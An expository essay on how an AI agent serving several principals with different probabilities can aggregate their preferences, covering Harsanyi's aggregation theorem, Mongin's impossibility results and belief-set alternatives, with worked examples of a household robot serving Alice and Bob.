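# Serving several principals who hold different beliefs: Pareto aggregation and its impossibilities

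## One agent, several principals, and Harsanyi's theorem for shared beliefs

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Under American agency law, which Kolt (2025) applies to AI systems in *Governing AI Agents*, both must consent to the agent acting for the principal and under the principal's control. Often one agent has several principals. A trustee manages a fund for siblings, a government acts for its citizens, and a machine may have to serve everyone who paid for it. Such principals can differ in what they want and in what they think will happen. Pareto aggregation is the attempt to build the agent's preferences from theirs so that whenever all the principals prefer one option to another, the agent does too.

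Much of the literature on principals and agents is about disloyalty, where agents know more than their principals or exceed their authority. Even a perfectly loyal agent has a problem when it serves several principals, because it is not obvious what it means to be loyal to people who disagree.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives two examples of a shared agent. In one, two nations, either allies or adversaries, consider jointly deploying an extremely powerful AI system and need to settle how far each nation's principles will govern it. In the other, a couple buys a domestic robot and the two owners give it conflicting commands. Critch worries partly that if the parties can't agree, each will get its own system. The couple's robots would then come into conflict on their owners' behalf, and the nations might enter an arms race that leaves each less time to check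 that its system is safe. How a shared agent would serve its principals therefore matters before anyone builds it.

### States, acts and expected utility

Suppose the couple's robot has one free afternoon, and the only relevant thing nobody knows is whether it will rain tomorrow. Rain and no rain are then the two *states of the world*: descriptions of whatever is uncertain and bears on the decision, exactly one of which will turn out true. An *outcome* is what the principals end up with, such as a bed of live seedlings or a clean car. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state. "Plant the seedlings" is, for the purposes of the theory, nothing more than "live seedlings if it rains, dead ones if it does not". (In their handbook chapter, Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, call acts "prospects" and outcomes "consequences".)

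Each principal *i* has a utility function uᵢ, which gives every outcome a number, and a probability function pᵢ, which gives every state a number between 0 and 1, the numbers adding up to 1. Write f(s) for the outcome of act f in state s. With k states, the *subjective expected utility* of f for principal *i* is

EUᵢ(f) = pᵢ(s₁)·uᵢ(f(s₁)) + … + pᵢ(sₖ)·uᵢ(f(sₖ)),

and principal *i* prefers f to g exactly when EUᵢ(f) is greater than EUᵢ(g). Both functions carry the index *i*. One person's expected utility uses that person's values and that person's beliefs.

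The running example of a difference in belief comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). Alice assigns probability 0.9 to the event R that a cake about to arrive is red, while Bob assigns it 0.1. R could be any other event they disagree about, such as rain tomorrow.

Can two reasonable people stay that far apart? With a roulette wheel they could hardly do so, since the construction of the wheel and a long record of spins would settle the matter. Economists reserve the word "risk" for situations like this, where the probabilities come with the problem, and use "uncertainty" for situations like a horse race, where they do not. For uncertainty the standard theory is that of the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Savage began with a person's ranking of acts, with no probabilities in it anywhere. He proved that if the ranking satisfies seven axioms, the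 person ranks acts as if by the formula above, with exactly one probability function and with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of its zero and its unit. (His own proof needs infinitely many states, so the finite formula is a simplification.)

On this view, a probability is a feature of somebody's preferences. The axioms constrain each person's preferences separately. Alice can assign an event probability 0.9 and Bob can assign it 0.1 while both satisfy all seven axioms, so by that standard neither has made a mistake.

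Talking would probably narrow the gap between Alice's and Bob's beliefs. Critch and Russell assume that this has already happened, so that each knows what the other believes and, knowing it, no longer wishes to revise their own beliefs. The agent has to work with whatever disagreement remains.

### Versions of the Pareto principle

The idea that the agent should respect unanimity comes in several strengths, and the differences matter for what one can prove.

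- *Pareto indifference*: if every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every principal strictly prefers one option to another, so does the agent.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds, and in addition, if no principal prefers g to f and at least one prefers f to g, then the agent prefers f.

When the options are acts and each principal judges them by his own probabilities and utilities, the Pareto principle is called *ex ante* because it applies before anyone knows which state is true.

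Weak Pareto nearly implies Pareto indifference, even though it applies only when every principal has a strict preference. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for what a very capable AI should aim at) contains a short proof. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and there is some pair, C and D, where everyone prefers C to D. One lottery gives A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε, and a second gives B with probability 1 − ε and D with probability ε. Everyone prefers the first, so by weak Pareto the agent does too, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, the lotteries approach A and B, so an agent with continuous preferences cannot prefer B to A. Pairing C with B and D with A instead shows that it cannot prefer A to B either.

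### The theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about what follows from Pareto indifference when the probabilities are given. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), the theorem filled a gap, because Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that one should add up different people's well-being, and welfare economics at the time hardly dealt with uncertainty.

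Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) uses the older framework of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, where the options are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. Their axioms require a ranking of lotteries to be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if someone prefers lottery L to lottery M, they also prefer a mixture of L and any third lottery to a mixture of M and that third lottery in the same proportions. A ranking that meets these conditions can be represented by a utility function that assigns each lottery the expected utility of its outcomes.

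With n principals and one agent, the theorem runs as follows. Suppose that

1. each principal's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms,
2. the agent's ranking satisfies them too, and
3. Pareto indifference holds.

Choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the principals and u₀ for the agent. Then there are fixed numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b such that, for every lottery L,

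u₀(L) = w₁·u₁(L) + … + wₙ·uₙ(L) + b.

The constant b makes no difference to any choice. What remains is a weighted sum, with the same weights for every lottery.

The proof begins by listing the principals' expected utilities for each lottery, such as (6, 0) for a lottery worth 6 to Alice and 0 to Bob. If two lotteries have the same list, every principal is indifferent between them, so the agent must be indifferent too. The agent's utility therefore depends only on the list. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each principal's expected utility for the mixture is halfway between his expected utilities for the two lotteries, so the mixture's list is halfway between their lists. The agent also maximises expected utility, so its value for the mixture is halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any other proportion. A function that preserves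 mixtures in this way is linear apart from a constant, so the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, plus a constant.

Nothing so far guarantees that the weights are positive. For example, an agent that reversed Alice's ranking would satisfy Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) notes that the weights can be chosen to be nonnegative under stronger Pareto conditions, and all strictly positive under strong Pareto. An agent with weight 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob satisfies weak Pareto even though it ignores Bob, because it never goes against a strict preference they share. Strong Pareto rules out this dictatorship if Alice is indifferent between two options and Bob is not.

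The word "choose" matters because the weights may not be unique. If Alice and Bob have the same utility function u, then u equals half of hers plus half of his, but also twice hers minus his. The weights are unique only if no principal's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

For some menu of lotteries, an agent with a different rule will choose against a preference that all its principals share. Suppose an agent cares about equality and values each outcome at the lower of the two principals' utilities. Doing what Alice wants gives utilities (1, 0), doing what Bob wants gives (0, 1), and a poor compromise gives (0.4, 0.4). Alice and Bob would both rather toss a fair coin to decide whose wish is followed, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The agent values both results of the toss at 0, so it values the toss at 0 and chooses the compromise, which it values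 at 0.4. According to the forum post, adding a separate term for equality when designing an AI risks creating a machine that chooses against a unanimous humanity.

A commenter under the post argued in the opposite direction. In the commenter's example, one principal wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. If an agent must leave neither principal worse off than fighting would, it has to prefer a fifty-fifty lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. But no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes. Someone persuaded by this example can keep the Pareto principle and give up premise 2, the expected-utility axioms for the agent. The theorem shows only that anyone who keeps all the premises must accept the weighted sum.

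### Shared probabilities at work

Harsanyi's lotteries carry their probabilities with them. Savage's acts do not, but if all the principals give each state the same probability p(s), the result carries over. Mongin and Pivato show why with a rearrangement of terms. The weighted sum adds up over principals, and each principal's expected utility adds up over states. Since p(s) is the same for everyone, it moves outside the bracket:

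w₁·EU₁(f) + … + wₙ·EUₙ(f) = p(s₁)·[w₁·u₁(f(s₁)) + … + wₙ·uₙ(f(s₁))] + … + p(sₖ)·[w₁·u₁(f(sₖ)) + … + wₙ·uₙ(f(sₖ))].

The brackets contain a utility function, and the factors in front of them form a probability function. So the sum is the subjective expected utility of a single agent that holds the principals' shared beliefs and whose utility function is the weighted sum of theirs.

Let R be the event that it rains tomorrow, and suppose for now that Alice and Bob both give it probability 0.6. The robot can plant Alice's seedlings, which survive only if it rains; wash Bob's car, which is worth doing only if it stays dry; or put up shelves, which both would quite like in any weather.

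| Act | Utilities if R | Utilities if not R | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant seedlings | Alice 10, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wash car | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Put up shelves | Alice 4, Bob 5 | Alice 4, Bob 5 | 4 | 5 |

With a weight of 1 on each principal, the totals are 6 for the seedlings, 8 for the car and 9 for the shelves, so the robot puts up the shelves. It plants the seedlings if Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's, and washes the car if her weight is less than three quarters of his. Between those ratios it still puts up the shelves. Tossing a coin between the seedlings and the car is worth 3 to Alice and 4 to Bob, which is less than the shelves are worth to either of them, so the robot never prefers the coin toss to the shelves when both weights are positive.

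### What the weights do not settle

The robot's choice in the example depended on the weights, which Harsanyi's premises do not fix. Giving Alice and Bob a weight of 1 each does not mean much by itself. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, and if we also divide her weight by ten, the robot behaves exactly as before. We can call two weights equal only if we have a way to compare Alice's unit of utility with Bob's. One convention rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. In the example this gives 0.6 for the seedlings, 0.4 for the car and 0.65 for the shelves, so the shelves still win narrowly. But the theorem does not include this convention, and someone could dispute it.

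Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi's use of the result as an argument for utilitarianism. Suppose Alice prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500. Her utility function then rises more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. As Mongin and Pivato explain, this inequality only restates her choice between gambles. Concluding that the second $500 would do her more good than the first requires assumptions beyond the axioms, connecting her utility function with her welfare. Sen also objected that the weights may change with the utility functions one starts from. Mongin answered this by proving a version of the theorem in which one rule, with fixed weights, covers every possible set of utility functions.

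Much of this debate matters less for an agent with a few owners than for moral philosophy, because the owners can bargain over the weights. Critch considers this possibility before rejecting fixed weights on the utilities when the principals' beliefs differ.

The remaining assumption is that the principals share the same probabilities. One commenter on the forum post thought that differences of belief hardly mattered for a very capable AI, which could form a better estimate than anyone and do what people would want if they knew as much as it did. Another was less sure, and thought it might depend on what prior probabilities are and whether people share them. The first view also has a practical difficulty. Alice and Bob must rely on the probabilities they have at the time to decide whether to build the AI at all, and a principal who dislikes the prospect can walk away and build his own.

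With their original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, planting is worth 9 to Alice and washing the car is worth 18 to Bob. These numbers can still be added, but p₁(s) and p₂(s) now differ, so there is no common probability to factor out, and the sum need not be the expected utility of any single agent. Mongin's most celebrated theorem, according to Baccelli and Pivato (2020) in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, is that the ex ante Pareto principle is essentially incompatible with differing beliefs, except under dictatorship.

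## Why no coherent agent can follow every unanimous preference

Two principals and one uncertain event are enough to produce the conflict. In the robot example, Alice's probability of rain tomorrow (R) is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Alice cares whether her seedlings live and Bob cares whether his car is clean, but neither cares about the other's outcome. If the robot has a single probability function p₀ and a single utility function u₀, and it obeys Pareto indifference, then it must give one of its owners no weight.

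### A proof for two principals

Write x for live seedlings and y for dead ones. Planting is then a ticket that pays x if it rains and y if it stays dry. Compare it with a lottery in which the robot spins a roulette wheel and Alice gets x with chance 0.9 and y with chance 0.1, whatever the weather. (The robot might buy her live plants from a nursery if the wheel comes up right.)

Alice maximises subjective expected utility and, like everyone else, accepts the wheel's chances. Both options are worth 0.9·u₁(x) + 0.1·u₁(y) to her, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is also indifferent, because he does not care which outcome occurs. Pareto indifference therefore requires the agent to be indifferent too, even though Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the ticket is to pay.

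The agent evaluates the ticket with its own single probability function. Its indifference means that

p₀(R)·u₀(x) + (1 − p₀(R))·u₀(y) = 0.9·u₀(x) + 0.1·u₀(y),

which rearranges to

(p₀(R) − 0.9)·(u₀(x) − u₀(y)) = 0.

Either the agent's probability of rain is exactly 0.9, or the agent does not care whether the seedlings live. This step assumes that live seedlings have the same utility for the agent in wet weather as in dry, an assumption economists call state-independent utility.

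Everyone agrees on the wheel's chances, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries on the wheel, and the agent's utility function u₀ is w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + b, where w₁ is Alice's weight. Bob's utility is the same for x and y, so u₀(x) − u₀(y) is w₁ times the difference for Alice. It can be zero, as the second possibility requires, only if w₁ is zero. So if Alice has any weight, the agent's probability of rain is 0.9.

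The same argument works for Bob. Washing the car is a ticket that gives him a clean car if the weather stays dry, and Bob gives dry weather a probability of 0.9. He is indifferent between this ticket and a wheel that gives him a clean car with chance 0.9, and Alice is indifferent because it is not her car. If Bob has any weight, the agent's probability of dry weather must be 0.9 and its probability of rain 0.1.

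No probability function gives rain both 0.9 and 0.1, so one of the weights is zero. Suppose it is Alice's. Bob's weight cannot also be zero, or the agent would be indifferent between all outcomes. The agent therefore gives rain Bob's probability, and the same argument applies to every other event. Its utility function is also Bob's, up to the choice of zero and unit, so Bob is a dictator over both beliefs and values.

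Pareto indifference alone would also allow a negative weight on Bob, as it does when beliefs are shared, but weak Pareto rules this out. Strong Pareto also rules out a zero weight on Alice, so no suitable agent exists under it.

### From Raiffa's example to a general theorem

An obvious way to avoid taking sides is to average. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described what goes wrong, using a panel of experts who advise a neutral decision maker. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives a version with two people, also called Alice and Bob. There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and Alice gives s₁ a probability of 0.2, while Bob gives it 0.7. They must choose between acts f and g.

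| Act | Alice's utility in s₁ and s₂ | Bob's utility in s₁ and s₂ | Average utility in s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
| g | 1 and 6 | 9 and 2 | 5 and 4 |

Alice values f at 4.4 and g at 5.0, while Bob values f at 4.1 and g at 6.9, so both prefer g. An agent that averages both their probabilities and their utilities gives s₁ a probability of 0.45. It values f at 6 and g at 4.45, so it chooses f.

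With averaged utilities, f is better than g in both states, so the agent prefers f whatever its probability function. With weights that add up to 1, the agent can choose g only if Alice's weight is below about 0.44 or above 0.70. Some combinations of weights and probability do make the agent choose g, but the proof above implies that the same agent would then violate a unanimous preference on some other pair of acts, unless it copied Alice or Bob.

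Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the problem is not limited to averaging. They looked for a procedure that a group could apply to any beliefs and values its members might have, with the group's beliefs depending only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They required the procedure for beliefs to respect unanimity and the resulting decisions to be Pareto optimal, and concluded that only dictatorial procedures for beliefs meet these conditions.

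The two-person proof does not need the requirement that beliefs and values stay separate, so letting the group's probability of rain depend partly on who has most to lose from rain would not avoid the result. The proof concerns whether any suitable agent exists for one particular Alice and one particular Bob, however its designers arrived at its beliefs. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, by contrast, concerns rules for combining any set of rankings that voters might submit.

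In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish obtained the result for two Bayesians, meaning agents who maximise subjective expected utility. They used Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which the outcome of an act in each state may be a lottery with known probabilities. Mongin gives the exact conclusion for this framework in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. Suppose the two principals have different probability functions, and no change of zero point, unit or sign turns one's utility function into the other's. Then an agent satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if it copies one principal's beliefs and either copies or reverses that principal's values. It satisfies weak Pareto if and only if it copies both the beliefs and the values of one principal. No agent satisfies strong Pareto.

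Both proofs assume state-independent utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane dropped this assumption in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991). They found that if the state-dependent utilities are identifiable, a compromise between two Bayesians is still possible only under very restrictive conditions.

### Mongin's theorem for any number of principals

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, moved the problem to Savage's framework and to groups of any size. That framework has no roulette wheel, but Savage's axioms imply that events can be divided without limit. So for any finite group with such beliefs, all the principals and the agent give some event a probability of exactly 0.9, and a ticket on that event can replace the wheel.

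An earlier version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993) traces the difficulty to placing too many conditions on a single set of preferences. The agent's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions plus a constant, and its probability function has to be a weighted sum of their probability functions.

The algebra is short when there are finitely many states. Set the utility of some reference outcome to 0 for everyone, so that the constants disappear. By Pareto indifference, the agent's expected utility for any act is a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Take an act that yields outcome x in state s and the reference outcome in every other state. For this act, the weighted sum becomes

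p₀(s)·u₀(x) = w₁·p₁(s)·u₁(x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(s)·uₙ(x).

An act that yields x in every state gives a second equation, with no probabilities in it:

u₀(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x).

If we substitute the second equation into the first, we get

w₁·[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]·u₁(x) + … + wₙ·[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]·uₙ(x) = 0,

and this must hold for every state and every outcome.

The results below depend on whether the principals' utility functions are *affinely independent*, meaning that no principal's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, even with negative weights. This condition makes the weights in Harsanyi's theorem unique. It also means that, for each principal, there is a pair of lotteries between which that principal has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, therefore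 calls it "Preference Diversity". Alice's and Bob's utility functions satisfy it in the example with the seedlings and the car.

If the utility functions are affinely independent, the last equation can hold for every outcome only if each term's coefficient is zero, so every principal with non-zero weight must have the same probabilities as the agent. If instead the principals' probability functions are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a similar argument shows that every principal with non-zero weight has the agent's utility function, though its zero, unit and sign may differ.

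Mongin's Proposition 5 covers Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, and his Proposition 7 covers strong Pareto.

| What is independent | Pareto indifference or weak Pareto (Proposition 5) | Strong Pareto (Proposition 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The principals' utilities | The agent's probabilities are those of one principal | No agent exists unless all the principals have the same probabilities |
| The principals' probabilities | The agent's utilities are those of one principal, or their reverse under Pareto indifference | No agent exists unless all the principals' utilities are the same, apart from zero, unit and possibly sign |
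| Both | The agent copies one principal entirely, or reverses his values under Pareto indifference | No agent exists |

Mongin considers one fixed set of principals, and a "dictator" is a principal whose probabilities or utilities match the agent's. A dictator need not have taken control, and several principals with the same beliefs can all be probability dictators at once.

For weak Pareto, Mongin has to assume that all the principals rank at least one pair of options in the same strict order. He shows that independent utilities guarantee such a pair in the Anscombe–Aumann framework. For example, Alice and Bob both prefer a fair coin toss between live seedlings and a clean car to one between dead seedlings and a dirty car. The same construction works for any number of people with independent utilities.

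### When the conflict disappears

If all the principals have the same probabilities, the agent can adopt them. Every bracket in the equation is then zero, so the equation holds for any weights, and Harsanyi's theorem applies as before.

Harsanyi expected this case to be the normal one because, as Metschl explains, he held that rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs. Robert Aumann later proved a related theorem: if two Bayesians start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. (Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.) If Alice and Bob still disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge, they must have started from different priors. Metschl adds that people often have to make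 a decision before their disagreement is resolved.

The conflict also disappears if the principals want the same things. Suppose Alice and Bob both care only about the seedlings and have the same utility function. Then the agent can adopt that function and take any weighted average of their probabilities, such as 0.5. If both expect more utility from one act than from another, the agent does too, because its expected utility is the same weighted average of theirs. Formally, each of them is a utility dictator, but neither has grounds to object, because the agent uses the utility function they share.

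More surprisingly, a coherent agent can also satisfy strong Pareto when the principals' interests are exactly opposed. Suppose Bob's utility is the negative of Alice's, their probabilities of rain are still 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and Alice gets a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0.1. The weighted sum of their expected utilities then ranks acts exactly as would an agent with Alice's values and a probability of rain of about 0.99. This agent satisfies strong Pareto because both weights are positive. But it is even more confident of rain than Alice is, and hardly anyone would call it a compromise.

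With three or more principals there are further exceptions. Mongin's Example 4 concerns affine dependence, where an agent may satisfy the Pareto conditions without copying anyone. A small case with a third owner, Carol, shows how this can happen. Carol cares about the seedlings and the car alike, and her utility function is the sum of Alice's and Bob's. Let the probabilities of rain now be 0.9 for Alice, 0.8 for Bob and 0.4 for Carol, and give them weights of 2, 3 and 3. The weighted sums in the two states are

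- if it rains: (2·0.9 + 3·0.4)·u₁ + (3·0.8 + 3·0.4)·u₂ = 3·u₁ + 3.6·u₂;
- if it stays dry: (2·0.1 + 3·0.6)·u₁ + (3·0.2 + 3·0.6)·u₂ = 2·u₁ + 2.4·u₂.

These are 0.6 times and 0.4 times the same utility function, 5·u₁ + 6·u₂, so the agent is coherent and gives rain a probability of 0.6. All three weights are positive, so the agent satisfies strong Pareto. Its beliefs differ from each person's, and so do its values. The two-person proof does not apply because no pair of outcomes matters to Alice alone. Whenever Bob is indifferent between two outcomes and Alice is not, Carol is not indifferent either.

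Under this solution, the owners cannot choose the weights. If they had bargained for equal weights, no probability the agent assigned to rain would make it coherent, since Alice's and Bob's beliefs differ. The solution also fails if Carol cares about even one thing that nobody else does, such as a bicycle. With more than two states, the same weights must work in each state separately, so the three principals' probability functions must allow the agent's to be both a mixture of Alice's and Carol's and a mixture of Bob's and Carol's.

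### How much disagreement is enough

Any difference in beliefs is enough to produce the impossibility. The two-person proof uses only the fact that the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are unequal, so it would also work with 0.51 and 0.49. The two people need to disagree about only one event. In a larger group with independent utilities, one person with different beliefs is enough to ensure that someone gets weight zero.

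The same sensitivity appears when principals have less definite beliefs. Nakamura allows each person to consider a set of probability functions and find some more plausible than others. The planner still has to ignore somebody unless at least one probability function is among the most plausible for everyone.

However, the agent's violation of the Pareto principle is less severe when the disagreement is small. Suppose Alice's and Bob's probabilities of rain are 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent uses 0.5. A bet transfers one unit of utility from Bob to Alice if it rains, and from Alice to Bob if it does not. Each of them expects to gain 0.02, while the agent expects neither to gain anything. If arranging the bet uses up 0.01 of each person's utility, they both still want it and the agent refuses. This violates the Pareto principle, but each of them gives up an expected net gain of only 0.01. If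 their probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, each would expect to gain 0.8. They would both want the bet even if arranging it used up 0.7 of each person's utility, and the agent would still refuse. Both cases are violations under the theorem, regardless of size, but someone designing a shared agent for people who nearly agree might reasonably tolerate the smaller one.

### Why more principals do not help

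For each principal with an interest of his own, the agent must either match that principal's probabilities or give him zero weight. Each extra principal therefore adds another condition, and the differences don't average out in a large group. If a hundred principals have independent utilities and no two share the same beliefs, at least ninety-nine of them get zero weight. If some share the same beliefs, the agent can give positive weight to everyone in that group, but then to nobody outside it.

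Having more principals can help in one way, by making their utility functions dependent. If only three final outcomes are possible, at most two utility functions can be affinely independent, so any third principal's is a combination of those two. A committee choosing among a few possible outcomes may therefore find agents like the one in Carol's example. Finding one is less likely when outcomes include what happens to each person separately. If every citizen cares at least a little about something that no other citizen cares about, such as the contents of his own garage, the utilities are independent however many citizens there are. Mongin concedes that with three or more principals the independence conditions are more technical and harder to interpret than the mild conditions that suffice for two.

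### Which premises can go

The premises seem modest in Mongin's example. An insurer consults a panel of experts about a new policy. He does not know how to elicit their probabilities, so he asks only which version of the policy each prefers. He wants to follow the experts when they all agree, and he wants his own choices to be as coherent as theirs. He cannot always do both, so he must give up at least one of the following premises.

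- *The principals disagree.* They could share information until their probabilities coincide. But if they stop short of complete agreement, the theorem still applies.
- *Every principal counts.* The agent could simply copy Alice, but Bob would then have little reason to help pay for it.
- *The agent has a single probability function.* It could instead use a belief set that reflects the range of opinion among its principals, and leave some pairs of acts unranked.
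- *Unanimity binds the agent on every act.* Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a version of Pareto indifference for cases where the principals' probabilities agree, and obtain an agent whose beliefs and utilities are both linear combinations of the principals'. Another option is to respect unanimity about outcomes only. Mongin has a "highly qualified" preference for this second approach. The argument for narrowing the principle is that people may agree on an act for opposed reasons, so that their unanimity is spurious.
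- *The agent values outcomes in the same way in every state.* Without this premise, the agent can simply maximise a weighted sum of its principals' expected utilities, which satisfies every version of the Pareto principle. With equal starting weights and the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Alice's utilities then count nine times as much as Bob's if it rains, and Bob's count nine times as much as hers if it stays dry.

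## Agents with several probabilities or incomplete preferences

In the two-person proof, the agent must give rain two different probabilities. One response is to let it hold both in a belief set, such as every probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent would then endorse a comparison between two options only when every probability in the set supports it.

Principals may also hold a range of probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine that the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some policy between 10% and 50%, while the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. The European Commission has to evaluate the policy for both.

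Write Eₚ[u(f)] for the expected utility of act f under the probability function p and the utility function u. Someone with belief set P has *Bewley preferences*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, if

f is at least as good as g exactly when Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P.

If f does better under some members of P and g under others, the person is undecided. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to f need not make the person prefer it to g. Bewley preferences satisfy all the usual conditions for expected utility except completeness, and if P has only one member they are ordinary expected-utility preferences.

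*Maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, also uses a belief set but ranks every pair of acts. It values each act at its worst expected utility,

V(f) = the minimum of Eₚ[u(f)] over all p in P,

and prefers the act with the higher value. Take a ticket worth 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise, and a belief set for rain of 0.4 to 0.6. A person with Bewley preferences is undecided between this ticket and a certain 0.45 units. A person who follows maxmin values the ticket at 0.4 and takes the 0.45.

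### Belief sets that overlap

Suppose that the principals and the agent all have Bewley preferences, and that the principals' utilities are affinely independent. The Pareto principle now requires that if every principal considers f at least as good as g, so does the agent. Danan and colleagues proved that the agent satisfies it if and only if

- its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' plus a constant, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and
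- every probability function in its belief set belongs to the belief set of each principal with positive weight.

Suppose Alice's probabilities of rain (R) range from 0.4 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0.3 to 0.6. If the agent takes both people into account, its belief set must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The tickets from the two-person proof show why. Alice never puts the probability of rain below 0.4, so she endorses planting the seedlings over a wheel that gives her live ones with chance 0.38, and Bob is indifferent. If the agent also considered a probability of 0.35, it could not endorse planting. Bob's ticket on dry weather likewise excludes every probability above 0.6. Conversely, if both principals consider f at least as good as g under all their own probabilities, they both do so under every probability in the overlap, and adding up their expected utilities with positive weights still ranks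 f at least as high as g.

The agent is therefore at least as definite as any principal who counts. By the same reasoning, the European Commission must use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

Now let Alice's range be 0.6 to 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 to 0.4. The ranges don't overlap, so the agent must give one of them zero weight. A wide range such as 0.1 to 0.9 does not help. Alice prefers planting to a wheel with chance 0.5, and Bob is indifferent, so the agent ought to agree with Alice, but the wide range leaves it undecided. The agent prefers one act to another only if that act is better under every probability in its set, so a larger set makes the agent endorse fewer unanimous preferences.

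This weakens the case for blaming the trouble on the agent's single probability. Danan and colleagues show that if every principal has a single probability function, an agent with Bewley preferences that obeys the Pareto principle must have one too. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent is still a copy of Alice or Bob. The principals' own uncertainty is what makes room for agreement, and when their ranges overlap, the agent does not need a belief set because it could use 0.5.

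One confident principal can remove that room. If Bob settles on exactly 0.5 and Alice keeps her range of 0.4 to 0.7, an agent that gives Bob any weight must use 0.5. A principal who wants his estimate to prevail therefore has a reason to claim more certainty than he has. But if he claims a precise probability outside the other's range, one of them will get no weight.

For principals whose belief sets do not overlap, Danan and colleagues propose a weaker condition. The agent must follow the principals' unanimous preferences only between *common-taste* acts, those whose possible outcomes all the principals assign the same utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent may then give every principal positive weight, and each of its probability functions must be a weighted average of functions from the principals' sets. If the two principals' probabilities for an event range from 0.6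 to 0.9 and from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent may use any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.5, which neither Alice nor Bob considers plausible.

If each principal has a single probability and the agent adopts the whole range between them, the agent is using a criterion that Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed in 2014. Mudekereza points out in *Robust Social Planning* (2025) that this criterion can leave some pairs of policies unranked, because one policy must be better than another under every belief in the range.

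### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

A belief set treats all its members alike and excludes everything else. Alice may instead find 0.51 the most plausible probability of rain, 0.5 slightly less plausible, and 0.2 far-fetched. Nakamura represents this with a function c that is zero for the most plausible probability functions and larger for less plausible ones. Act f is at least as good as g exactly when

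Eₚ[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p.

So f may do worse than g under p by up to c(p). An ordinary belief set is the special case where c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

With these preferences, the Pareto principle requires the agent's most plausible probabilities to be among the most plausible for every principal who counts. A small calculation shows why merely being open to each other's estimates is not enough. Let c be (p − 0.51)² for Alice and (p − 0.49)² for Bob, where p is the probability of rain. Compare a ticket that gives Alice t units of utility if it rains with a wheel that gives her t units with chance 0.505. She considers the ticket at least as good if

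t·(p − 0.505) + (p − 0.51)² ≥ 0 for every p,

which holds when t is 0.02 or less. With larger stakes she is undecided. With very small stakes c excuses nearly every shortfall, and she behaves almost as if her only probability were 0.51.

If Alice counts, the agent must endorse the small ticket too, so its most plausible probability of rain must be at least 0.505. Bob's matching ticket on dry weather requires it to be at most 0.495. No agent can satisfy both requirements.

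The violations are small, as with bets between owners who nearly agree. An agent that used 0.5 would go against Alice on such tickets only if the stakes were below 0.04 units.

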